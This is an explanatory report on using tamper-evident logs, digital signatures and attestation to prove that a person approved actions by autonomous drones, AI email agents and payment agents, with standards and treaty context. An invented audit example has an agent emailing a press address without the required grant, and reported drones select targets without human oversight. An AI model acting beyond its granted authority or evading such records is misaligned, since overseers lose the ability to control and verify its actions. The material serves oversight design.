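# Tamper-evident decision logs and attestation as evidence of human approval

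## What these records are meant to prove

A tamper-evident decision log is a record of who authorized which action, built so that anyone who alters it later leaves a trace. Engineers and arms-control researchers have proposed such logs as a way for a state or a firm to prove that a person approved what a machine did, such as a missile launch, a bank transfer or an email sent by an AI agent. They have also proposed signed commands, black-box recorders and hardware that reports what software it runs for the same purpose. Approval here means the recorded act by which a person, the approver, authorizes a stated action before the machine carries it out. The verifier is whoever checks the evidence afterwards, such as an auditor, a court, a rival state or a treaty body (the international organization that would inspect records under an agreement).

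Suppose an operator at a distant control station watches video from an armed drone, picks out a vehicle and fires a missile at it. The government whose soldiers were in the vehicle wants to know whether a person or the drone's computer decided on the strike, but the two cases look alike from the ground. Around 40 countries have armed uncrewed aircraft, according to *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024). Many states want to ban weapons that choose their own targets while still allowing remotely operated weapons, which select and engage targets only on a human operator's command. Such a ban depends on someone being able to distinguish between the two.

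After a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, Ukrainian investigators had to work out whether anyone had been steering it. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarizes The New York Times's reporting, gives the Ukrainian experts' reasons for thinking nobody was: the drones had no antennas for linking to an operator, the group of about six emitted no radio signals, and small Nvidia computers inside them held terrain images and readable code for recognizing targets. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had directed the drone toward a particular gas station, and it selected the final target by itself.

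The wreckage was enough to answer the question in that case because the drone had no antenna to receive a last-minute human command. An antenna would have shown only that somebody could have given an order. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, makes a similar point about chips. A drone without a specialized AI chip probably cannot act alone, but a person may still have chosen the targets of a drone that has one. Military drones may also destroy themselves or encrypt their data. In some disputes, there is no wreckage to examine at all. A 2021 United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that use but acknowledged that Turkish platforms can field the technology. A description of what the drone can do cannot establish what it did in Libya.

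Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, urged governments to act on autonomous weapons at a United Nations conference in Geneva the following week. On 21 November the conference agreed to start developing international rules but left open whether they would be binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*).

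### Why inspecting the weapon beforehand cannot answer the question

A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays, guns and mounting points under the wings. Altmann would prefer such a ban but thinks it is no longer achievable, because too many armies already own these vehicles and will not give them up. The remaining option is a rule about who makes the decision. Under such a rule, the difference between a lawful and an unlawful weapon lies in its control software.

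Gubrud and Altmann (2013) note in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that a weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets, then waits for a person's "go", may be one software switch away from operating without that person. A Ukrainian test around mid-2024 fits that description. According to a report discussed in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight after their users switched them to "Terminator mode". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* says the test used ten quadcopters. Inspecting the airframes the day before would have revealed very little about whether a person would approve each strike.

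Armed forces would consider it far too intrusive to let inspectors read the software instead. Even if they allowed it, the owner could load a different version as soon as the inspectors had left, so a clean result would only be evidence about the software installed during the inspection. Gubrud and Altmann therefore call it "virtually impossible" to verify that no autonomous option exists. They do see one way to check in advance, because a militarily potent autonomous weapon would probably need large-scale testing, which is hard to hide. Detecting such tests may expose a programme, but it cannot show who decided on a given strike by a weapon that both sides accept as lawful.

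The proposals therefore rely on evidence that the owner gathers at the time of the action and a verifier checks later. In the Gubrud and Altmann scheme, for example, a state keeps its own record of each attack and gives a treaty body only a code that would reveal later changes to the record.

Firms have the same problem with payments and AI agents, usually with far more actions and less at stake in each. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol from the company ChainIT, is meant to establish whether someone with current authority acted "on the same transaction that was evaluated and approved". Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, points out that agents commonly log in with their users' access tokens and API keys, so the service they log in to cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, imagines a firm that claims "a person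 approves every external email" and asks which records would support that claim.

### The building blocks

A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if any bit of the data changes. Under the widely used SHA-256, the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" has a hash beginning d7a8fbb3. With a full stop added, the hash begins ef537f25. A verifier who received a hash in March can ask for the full file in December, compute its hash and check that the two match. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) builds its audit method for AI agents on this comparison. Nobody can work backwards from a hash to recover an hour of video. A short text, such as an order, is less safe because an outsider can hash every plausible wording and look for a match, so designers add a secret random number to the text before hashing it.

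A hash does not identify who made it, so the approver also needs a key pair, with a secret key that stays with the approver and a public key that anyone may have. The approver uses the secret key to make a digital signature, a code computed from the message, and anyone with the public key can check it. If an operator signs "release one missile at target 7" and somebody changes the 7 to an 8, the check fails. To stop people reusing old signatures, the checker can send a new random number, called a challenge, and require the approver to sign that too. Passkeys for logging in to websites work this way, and the secret key often sits in a chip that signs without releasing it.

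A timestamp ties data to a time. If the operator's own computer supplies the time, the timestamp is about as reliable as the operator's word. A better method is to send the record's hash to an outside service, which adds the time and signs both. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates on AI agents, does this under an internet standard, RFC 3161. The service's signature shows that the record existed by that time. The record might be older, but a challenge issued shortly before helps to rule that out. For approvals, the order of events matters. In Zhao's invented example, a server records a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the agent logs sending it at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs delivery at 10:02:15. An approval recorded at 10:02:20 would have been a ratification of an email already sent.

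A log is a sequence of such entries. To make changes visible, designers chain the entries so that each carries a hash that depends on the previous hash. In simplified notation, *hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)*, where *rᵢ* is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". Suppose a log has three entries, for launch, strike and return. Editing the strike entry changes the second hash, so the third no longer matches. The log's owner can recompute every hash from the edit onward, but the change can still be detected if a party that does not run the log holds a checkpoint, which is a hash summarizing the whole log at one moment.

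A recorder captures the context in which a decision was made. For the log entry "14:02:07, release approved, operator 12", it holds the video shown on the operator's screen in the preceding seconds and perhaps a camera view of the operator's hands.

Attestation is a signed report from a device about its identity and the software it has loaded. A security chip in a control station might hash the control program at start-up, add the verifier's challenge and sign the result. The verifier then compares the hash with that of the release inspectors examined. This partly fixes the weakness of prior inspection, since the report can come from the day of the strike. But the hash only identifies the program, so someone must still have read that program and found no autonomous mode in it.

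### Tamper-evident is not tamper-proof

Tamper-evident means that a verifier can detect later changes to a record. Zhao lists being tamper-proof, meaning that nobody can make such changes, among the things no record can establish. In Ganesan's design for AI agents, for example, a separate program signs a record of each action and also emits a regular signed "heartbeat". An administrator can still switch the program off, but this stops the heartbeat and leaves a provable gap.

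A gap in a log does not show what happened during that time. In one of Zhao's cases, a server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration, and the right verdict on that hour's email is "undecidable". An operator with something to hide may well prefer a gap to an honest entry, so tamper-evidence deters such an operator only where the rules penalize gaps.

### Eight conditions

Suppose a verifier holds a signed order for a strike, and the signature is valid. The verifier can conclude that a person decided on the strike only if all of the following are true.

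1. The key signed this message.
2. The named person controlled the key. A colleague who borrows the operator's smart card produces equally valid signatures.
3. That person was looking at the real action. A hacked console can display a truck and submit the coordinates of a bus for signature.
4. The machine did what the person approved and nothing else.
5. The record is unchanged.
6. No action is missing from the record. This property is completeness.
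7. The information behind the decision was true and sufficient.
8. The person had the time, the competence and the freedom to refuse.

Cryptography can show that the message was signed with the key, as long as the key has stayed secret. It can also show that the record has not changed since an outsider received a checkpoint.

Attestation does little to connect a signing key with a person. In *Why Digital Signatures Are Not Signatures*, Schneier (2000) argued that mathematics cannot bridge the gap between a person and their computer, because the computer makes the signature and the person has to trust it about what is being signed. A chip that guards the key does not solve this problem if it takes its input from the same untrusted computer. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and suggest physical keys for which operators are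 personally accountable. In Ganesan's design, the approver reads a summary of the action and signs a hash of the action, which prevents anyone from reusing the approval for a different one. But the approver still relies on the software to show a summary that matches the hash, and Ganesan's threat model excludes attackers with administrator rights on the machine. The usual remedy is a trusted display, a screen that the software requesting approval cannot alter.

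Whether the machine then kept to the approved action depends on its engineering and has to be checked by observation. If the operators at Zaporizhzhia had signed their order to fly to the gas station, the signature would have passed verification, and the drone would still have picked its own target at the end.

The claims made for these systems are most often overstated when they concern completeness. *Mandato* promises that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". That is fair for entries that reached both the log and a checkpoint. But the checks do not reveal an action that was never logged, because its absence breaks no hash or signature. In Zhao's example, an agent's log verifies and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four. The fourth was found through an independent record, meaning a record of the same actions written by someone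 the audited party does not control.

Cryptography can show nothing about the quality of a decision beyond what the record contains. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that each record of a human decision include the approver's identity and authority, the information presented, the decision and the time. This lets a verifier see what the approver saw, but it doesn't show that the information was true, because a doctored image can be hashed just as a genuine one can. Nor can a record show that the approver understood the image or felt able to refuse, which most accounts of meaningful human control require. A record can sometimes show that the approver didn't weigh the decision, as when the timestamps put an approval a fifth of a second after the image appeared. Altmann would treat implausibly fast reactions, or more separate swarms than a force has operators for, as grounds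 for an inquiry.

All eight conditions have to hold at once. If they were independent and each were 95 percent likely, all eight would hold about 66 percent of the time. They are not independent, so the true figure could well be higher. But the same dependence helps an attacker, who may be able to display the wrong target, send the wrong command and keep the strike out of the log by compromising a single console.

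## Writing the claim so that records can settle it

A verifier cannot test any of the eight conditions against a claim as vague as "a person approves every action". When the firm says a person approves every external email, its auditor has to guess whether one click can approve ten emails, whether an approval given afterwards counts, and whether a message to a subsidiary is external. The claim also doesn't specify a period or any records. If the firm settles these points only after the auditor has opened the logs, it can choose the reading that fits the logs.

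Zhao proposes fixing four things before anyone reads a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records needed and who writes each one, and the rule for turning those records into a verdict. A claim that specifies all four is auditable if the auditor can obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it doesn't refer to a policy that an action could break.

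The method comes from accountancy. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking statements other than historical financial accounts, practitioners ask before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Independent evidence is harder to get for AI agents. An accountant can check a company's payment records against its bank's records, but an agent's action may leave no trace outside the agent's own log. The software that asks for approval often also records the answer.

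Zhao's decision rule allows three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. If the breach is that something is missing, such as an approval, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the approval may have been given but be missing from the log. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each one conformed. In all other cases the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the record that would have settled it.

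### One month of email

Zhao gives a worked example, with invented records, of a firm whose agent may read one folder of documents, summarize it and email documents to people. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant. A grant is a permission from an authorization server, the system that signs users in and decides what software may do for them. The grant must name the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve them together.

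Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, and the authorization server logs the grants. Every external email has to pass through the mail gateway, which logs deliveries and computes the hash of each attachment itself. The firm's identity team exports the grant log and its IT department exports the delivery log, so the team that runs the agent handles neither.

This promise is narrower than the original sentence. P-7 covers only emails with attachments, so the agent could paste a confidential memo into the body of an email without breaching it. Anyone who publishes the verdict should list such exclusions next to it.

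Suppose the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which is Zhao's state A. It includes an approval step, and it lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside law firm. The excess permission is worth fixing. But the configuration doesn't record any emails, so the auditor can't use it to determine whether the claim about March is true. A screenshot of the approval setting wouldn't settle the claim either.

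State B adds the logs for an email of 4 March with the identifier tx-19. The agent's entry cites grant g-5531. The authorization server recorded user alvarez approving that grant three seconds earlier for the same recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway delivered a file with a matching hash to that recipient. The agent's entry alone would prove little, since its software could write any grant number in its own log. But records from two systems outside the agent's control match the entry, so the email met P-7. The March claim still requires the same match for every other delivery.

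In state C, the gateway delivered email tx-23 to a press address on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window under alvarez's account, but no grant. The server's log is complete for the period when anyone could have issued a grant, and it contains none that covers this email. The email therefore broke P-7, which contradicts the claim about March.

The log can establish only that the agent's own interface recorded a "yes" click under the alvarez account. The firm might argue, perhaps correctly, that alvarez made the click, and Zhao accepts that the user may have meant to send the email. If the firm rewrote P-7 to accept such clicks, tx-23 would no longer be a proven breach. But the firm could then never get the claim supported, because the audited party would be the only source for the approvals.

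For tx-31, in state D, the agent's entry has neither a grant number nor the identifier that would link it to other logs, and the server's log for that hour was lost in the storage migration. No surviving record contains an approval, but one may have existed, so whether the email was approved remains undecidable. Zhao reports the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

Zhao's suggested repairs include logging the linking identifier on every email and having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers anything. The gateway check would have stopped tx-23 instead of exposing it afterwards. Zhao has not yet tested the method. Testing it would involve planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and measuring how often the method gives the right verdict and how long each check takes.

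### Why one exception outweighs many good records

The March claim is about every email, so supporting it takes far more evidence than contradicting it. One email sent without a grant contradicts it, but to support it, the records have to rule out any such email. Suppose the gateway delivered 2,000 emails with attachments and the auditor matches 1,999 of them to grants. If the grant log for the last one is missing, the claim is still unsupported. Checking a sample doesn't help much either, because a random sample of 100 would miss a single email without a grant among the 2,000 95 percent of the time.

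Even matching all 2,000 would not be enough if email could leave the firm by another route. Zhao therefore asks for evidence of coverage, such as a gateway that all external email must pass through. The agent's own log cannot provide this evidence, even if every signature in it verifies.

A verdict of "contradicted" also rests on assumptions. For tx-23, the auditor assumes that the grant log is complete and that the gateway and the server accurately recorded what passed through them. Zhao's proof also assumes that the agent's team may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. That seems reasonable for a team defending itself, which would gain nothing by inventing an unapproved email, but it is less safe if someone on the team has a grudge.

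A firm with thousands of low-stakes actions may prefer a claim it can realistically support, such as "at least 99 percent of external emails had a prior grant". A single exception would no longer refute the claim, and a random sample of about 300 emails from a complete delivery log, with no exceptions, would support it at 95 percent confidence. Zhao does not discuss sampling. This kind of claim is probably wrong for weapons, since a treaty that tolerated one unapproved strike in a hundred would be hard to defend.

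### The same form for a weapons claim

A government's statement that "a human operator decides on every strike" has the same faults as the firm's sentence about email. "Decides" might mean that the operator picked out the vehicle. It might also mean that the operator sent the drone to a gas station and the software picked the target, as reportedly happened at Zaporizhzhia. "Every strike" might or might not include drones that destroy themselves by crashing into the target. An invented version in Zhao's form could look like this:

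| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Engagement rule 4, version 2: before each missile release, a qualified operator selects the target and signs an order for one missile at that target. An order for an area or a class of vehicles does not count. |
| Actions and period | Every missile that the armed drones of one named air wing release outside training ranges, 1 April to 30 June 2026 |
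| Records and writers | Order log (an authorization server at headquarters); release log (the drones' weapon computers, which the wing runs); missile ledger (the depot, under the logistics command); count of missiles by serial number on the first and last day (inspectors from the treaty body) |
| Decision rule | Contradicted if the records establish a release and the complete order log holds no earlier order covering it. Supported if the records account for every missile and an earlier order covers each release. Otherwise undecidable. |

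The policy is stricter than P-7, which lets a person approve a batch of actions. Zhao argues that asking people to approve every action may encourage them to approve without thinking, and that an auditor can still check a batch with a fixed recipient and a fixed list of documents. An auditor could check a list of identified targets in the same way. An order to attack any tank in a valley is different because the drone's software would compile the list.

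Suppose the wing's depot held 60 missiles on 1 April and 22 on 30 June, with no deliveries in between. The order log contains 37 orders, but 38 missiles are gone. The extra missile may have been aboard a drone that crashed, so the count alone can't settle the claim. If the release log shows that a drone fired that missile at 03:12 on 9 May, and the order log is complete for the period when an operator could have ordered the shot, the records contradict the claim.

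Whether a record's writer counts as independent depends on who is checking the record. In the email case, the team that runs the agent does not control the gateway, which may be enough for the firm's own auditor. A rival state would treat the wing, headquarters and the depot as a single party, since one government commands all three and could order them to make their logs agree. Of the four records in the table, it would have good reason to trust only the inspectors' count, which can show that a missile is gone but not who chose the target.

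Inspectors also need a right to see the records. If the treaty gives them no access to the order log, the claim is not auditable, and everyone can know that before the first strike. The treaty should also set the claim's scope, because a government free to choose it could assign autonomous weapons to a different wing and still earn an accurate "supported" for this one. Zhao leaves open whether a lack of evidence in the records should ever count as a violation. A treaty could avoid that question by making the loss of an order log a breach in itself, without any finding about the strike.

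### What laws and standards require so far

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the logs are meant to help detect risks, let providers monitor a system once it is on the market, and let the organizations that use it monitor its operation. The Act sets minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd. These logs must identify the people responsible for verifying the results, which is a step towards evidence of approval, but the requirement applies to only this kind of system. Zhao objects to relying on Article 12 more generally because it does not specify which records would settle a claim or who should write them.

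Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A log full of confirmations is not evidence that they can do either.

These duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The date for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. The date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An email agent would have to comply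 only if its use or product counts as high-risk. The Act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes, so it would not help check the strike claim.

The international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is close to completion. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) described it in June, when it had just become a final draft. According to ISO's project record, which Zhao cites, it entered the final ballot (stage 50.20) on 28 August and was still at that stage in mid-September. A European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and was awaiting approval in late September. The European standard is intended to become a harmonised standard, in which case providers who follow it would be presumed to meet the corresponding duties in the Act.

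ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the public draft of the international standard, lets organizations choose which events to log according to risk. Its three categories of trigger for logging are ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. The technical documentation must, where applicable, specify any interaction with human controllers and justify the accuracy of timestamps. Log entries should follow the order of events "where technically feasible", a qualification that matters to anyone trying to show that an approval came before the action. The draft also allows the logging component to be inside or outside the AI system, so a firm could apparently conform with no record from a second writer, though the final text may differ.

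State C has a close parallel in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Under the draft, exchanges in which an agent pauses to ask the user for confirmation "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and developers must tie them to a grant from the authorization server. For example, the server can send a request to an authenticator app on the user's phone, so that the agent's interface never handles the approval. The draft warns that the protocol it suggests for this does not fit well when the agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

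The draft also requires tamper-evident audit records, whose minimum content includes the agent, the person it acts for, the action requested and the time. It does not require details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent asked to send an email and the server allowed it, but an auditor could not apply P-7 using that log alone. Kasselman and colleagues leave the policy itself to each organization.

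The IETF text creates no legal duty. According to the minutes of an IETF meeting in July 2026, several people favoured adopting it and one objected that it conflated definitions. The working group later adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it in September with *AI Identity Management System*, which keeps the wording on confirmations. The new version is also a work in progress and, like any Internet-Draft, expires after six months unless someone updates it.

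## Signing a command so that it names one person and one action

In the invented strike claim, engagement rule 4 requires a qualified operator to sign an order for one missile at one target. If the signed text is only "release approved", anyone who copies the signed message can send it to a different drone next week, and the signature will still be valid. The text therefore has to specify the action, and linking the key to a person requires something outside the text.

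### Making and checking a signature

ECDSA, a widely used signature method, uses points on a curve, which can be added together to get other points on the curve. *G* is a fixed, public starting point, and *dG* means the sum of *d* copies of *G*. The operator's secret key is a random number *d*, and the public key is the point *Q = dG*. A phone can compute *Q* from *d* in milliseconds, even when *d* is nearly 80 digits long, but nobody has published a practical way to compute *d* from *Q*. The arithmetic on numbers below keeps only the remainder after division by *n*, the number of different points that repeated addition of *G* can produce.

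1. The control software writes the command *m* in a fixed format and computes its hash, *z = H(m)*.
2. The operator's signing chip picks a new secret random number *k* and computes the point *kG*. The number *r* is the horizontal coordinate of that point.
3. The chip computes *s = (z + rd)/k*. The signature is the pair *(r, s)*.

To check the signature, the drone hashes the command it received to get *z* and computes the point *R = (z/s)G + (r/s)Q*. It accepts the signature if the horizontal coordinate of *R* equals *r*. This works because *Q = dG*, so *R = ((z + rd)/s)G = kG*. If somebody has changed target 7 to target 8, *z* and *R* are both different. The drone never needs *d*, so capturing it doesn't let anyone sign orders.

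The format has to be fixed because listing the target and the number of missiles in a different order changes the command's hash but not its meaning. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which lets software agents deal with online shops, therefore requires programs to put data into a standard form before signing.

A signature certifies only where a message came from, even if the key and algorithm are secure. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching a mathematical proof that the action satisfies a formally written policy, though somebody would still have to write the right policy.

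### One command, field by field

Suppose operator 12 wants drone 0417 to fire at a vehicle on 12 May 2026. The order must contain at least the fields below and an identifier for the operator's key.

| Field | Example | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Release one missile | Someone passes off an approval to follow the vehicle as an approval to fire, or fires two missiles on one approval |
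| Target | Track 7, its coordinates and the hash of its image | The control software substitutes another vehicle |
| Device | Drone 0417, missile 2 | A second drone receives a copy of the order and also fires |
| Policy version | Engagement rule 4, version 2, with the hash of its text | The force later defends the strike under a looser rule |
| Time window | Release between 14:02:10 and 14:02:40 | The drone fires minutes later, when a bus has stopped beside the vehicle |
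| One-time number | A random number that the drone sent at 14:02:00 | Someone resends the order and the drone fires again |
| Expiry | The drone must accept the order by 14:02:20 | The link drops, the operator orders another drone to fire instead, and then the first order arrives too |

The target is the hardest field to specify. "Track 7" is a label from the drone's tracking software, which may give the same number to another vehicle after a restart. Coordinates go out of date when the vehicle moves. A verifier can later use the image hash to confirm which picture the order referred to, but only if somebody kept the picture. An order for a moving target probably needs all three.

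The time fields rely on the drone's clock, which an attacker may be able to shift by faking satellite navigation signals. The one-time number offers some protection because the drone generates it, and can use an internal timer to reject any order that takes more than 20 seconds to come back. The drone also has to keep a record of the numbers it has used, and it should save each one to permanent memory before firing. If it saved the number afterwards, a crash between firing and saving could leave the order usable again.

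Login tokens have some of these fields but do not name an action. In Alibaba's framework for AI agents, a token identifies the user and the program that may use the token, typically expires after an hour, and includes a one-time number that ties it to one login session. An auditor could use it to show that alvarez, the user in Zhao's email example, had logged in, but not that alvarez approved an email.

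### Connecting the key with a person

Somebody has to register the public key *Q* to operator 12. Usually an issuer signs a certificate that contains the operator's name and *Q*, and everyone who trusts the issuer accepts that *Q* belongs to that operator. If the air force issues the certificates, a rival state has only the air force's claim as evidence that the key belongs to a person, not a server. A treaty could let inspectors watch the operators register their keys.

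If the secret key sits in a hardware token, such as a smart card or a USB security key, signing requires the physical token. WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, also reports what the holder did with the token. The server sends a challenge, which for this purpose can be the hash of the command, and the token returns

*signature = Sign(d, A ‖ H(C))*

Here *C* contains the challenge and the website's address. *A* contains data from the token, including two flags. The user presence flag shows that somebody touched the token or made a similar gesture, and the user verification flag shows that the token also checked a PIN, a fingerprint or a face. The signature covers both flags, so nobody can turn one on afterwards.

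By the standard's default, user verification is preferred but not required, so a token may sign after a touch alone. A designer who wants evidence about the person has to require verification and check the user verification flag on every signature.

Even then, the flag shows only that somebody passed the check. An operator can tell a deputy the PIN, and many phones let their owner add a second person's fingerprint. The device does the biometric comparison itself and sends the server only the result. This protects the operator's privacy, but the server cannot check whose finger it was. Many passkeys also sync through a cloud account, which puts the same secret key on several devices. For a weapon, the key should probably stay in a single chip.

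Requiring signatures from *k* of *n* people makes forgery harder. Suppose two of three officers must sign, and an attacker has an independent 1 percent chance of obtaining each officer's key. The chance of obtaining at least two keys is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 1 in 3,400, compared with 1 in 100 for a single officer's key. The benefit shrinks if all three officers use the same console, because an attacker who controls it may be able to get them all to sign the wrong order.

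Some *k*-of-*n* schemes split one secret key into shares, and any *k* holders can together produce a single ordinary signature. This is convenient, but the signature usually doesn't reveal which holders took part, so separate signatures on the same command are better evidence of who approved it. The approval rule must also count people rather than keys, since one officer with two smart cards could otherwise satisfy a two-person requirement alone.

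### The precedent of nuclear command

Nuclear forces have worked on this problem since the early 1960s. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. A permissive action link is a lock in the weapon that prevents whoever has the weapon from arming it without the right code.

The two-person rule keeps any individual from carrying out a critical step alone. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers compare the order with codes from a safe, then turn their keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The US president carries a card with a code that identifies him to the military command centre, and no law requires anyone else to agree with his decision to launch.

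A code can show that an order came from someone with authority only if the code is kept secret. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the unlock code for Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using that code to enable or launch a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock provided little evidence of authority, because every crew knew the code.

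If the codes are secret, a matching code shows that the order came from someone who held the authority, or at least the codes. It cannot show whether the decision was sound, because an insane president would read out the same code as a sane one. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for missile duty, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

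Nuclear codes are also less useful than digital signatures for convincing outsiders. The launch crew checks an order against its own copy of the code, so it could in principle write a matching order itself. The drone in the example holds only the public key, which cannot produce signatures.

### Approving one action, a batch or a class of actions

An approver can sign each command, sign a list of commands, or sign limits within which a machine may act later. The mathematics of signing is the same in all three cases, but the verifier can draw different conclusions from each.

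If alvarez approves 40 emails one at a time, the auditor has 40 signatures and can conclude that alvarez's key approved each email. If the server also records when each signature was made, the auditor can notice that all 40 came within 20 seconds.

If alvarez approves the emails as a batch, the signed command is the whole list. Nobody can add a 41st email or change a recipient without invalidating the signature. Each email still needs its own one-time number so that the agent can't send it twice. The auditor can conclude that every email was on the approved list, but there is only one approval time, and the signature doesn't show whether alvarez read beyond the first few lines.

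To delegate in advance, alvarez signs a text that describes a class of actions and contains the public key of the agent that may carry them out. The agent later signs each actual command with its own key. The auditor checks both signatures and whether the command falls within the class. These checks support the claim that a person set the limits, but not that a person approved a particular email, because nobody saw the email before the agent sent it. Engagement rule 4 excludes orders of this kind.

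Limits on totals need more than a signature. If an agent with a $1,000 limit requests two payments of $600 at the same moment, two servers may each check the total before either payment is recorded, and both payments may go through. *Provable Authority* addresses this by reserving the amount before issuing a single-use credential. It also checks the agent's authority against the company's current record, so a permission the company has withdrawn should fail.

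An agent may also pass part of its authority to other agents. Cryptography can stop it from passing on more than it received. But according to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the choice of permissions may depend on an AI model, so a person may have signed limits that the model proposed.

### Signed permissions for AI agents

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential that lets an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has granted the necessary permissions. The credential extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use for logins and permissions.

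In one example from South and colleagues, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent a video assessment that it can't process, and the doctor overlooks the agent's warning that it did not use all the information. A credential that stated the agent's limitations could have prompted the portal to request human review. South and colleagues allow the credential to be linked to the person through anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity, so some credentials would identify the person far better than others. The credential is evidence of delegation, and a verifier would need a further signature to conclude that the person approved a particular action.

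*Mandato* puts a proxy, a program that relays messages, between the agent and its tools. Each mandate specifies the principal who grants the authority, the agent's key and model version, the tools it may use, limits on their inputs, the period of validity and whether the agent may delegate further. The principal's signature covers all these fields. The principal can be an organization signing with a company seal, in which case the signature doesn't name a person.

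Each permission belongs to one of three classes, which determines whether the proxy allows the action, waits for a person to confirm it, or refuses it. The principal's signature is therefore evidence of who decided, for example, that payments over $500 need confirmation. The log format has fields for the time, the tool call, the mandate, the outcome, the result of each check and the chained hash, but not for a signature by the person who confirmed the action, so a verifier has to trust the proxy's operator about who that was. Having that person's security key sign the hash of the waiting call would fix this.

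*Mandato* also allows ratification, in which a principal signs off on an action that the proxy had earlier refused or referred to a person. The log keeps the original entry and adds the ratification, so an auditor can avoid counting the ratification as prior approval. The system was still being built in August 2026, and the paper includes a test plan but no results.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies signed mandates to shopping. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops sign-in standards, is drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent for its own agent payment standards.

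In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the final shopping cart, and two mandates include its hash. The Checkout Mandate gives the merchant evidence that the agent may buy those goods. The Payment Mandate authorizes a particular amount, payee and payment method, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Because both mandates contain the same hash, a thief can't use the payment authorization for a different purchase.

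A buyer who is present sees and approves the final cart. Otherwise the buyer approves "open" mandates with limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for the actual purchase. In a sample from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the open mandates allow the agent to buy one pair of gold sneakers from one merchant, for up to $200, within an hour. Thirteen seconds later the agent signs a payment of $199. The signatures show that the purchase was within the limits, but not that a person saw the $199 price.

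Even the buyer's approval may not carry the buyer's own signature. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes two models. In one, the buyer holds a credential from an outside issuer. In the other, the company that provides the agent asks for the buyer's consent and then signs with the company's key. AP2's *Flow Examples* call the key "user_sk", for the user's secret key, in both cases. In the second model, the signature shows that the company vouches for the buyer's consent. That may satisfy a merchant, but in a dispute between the buyer and the company, the signature has the same weakness as the chat-window click in Zhao's example, because one of the parties produced the evidence.

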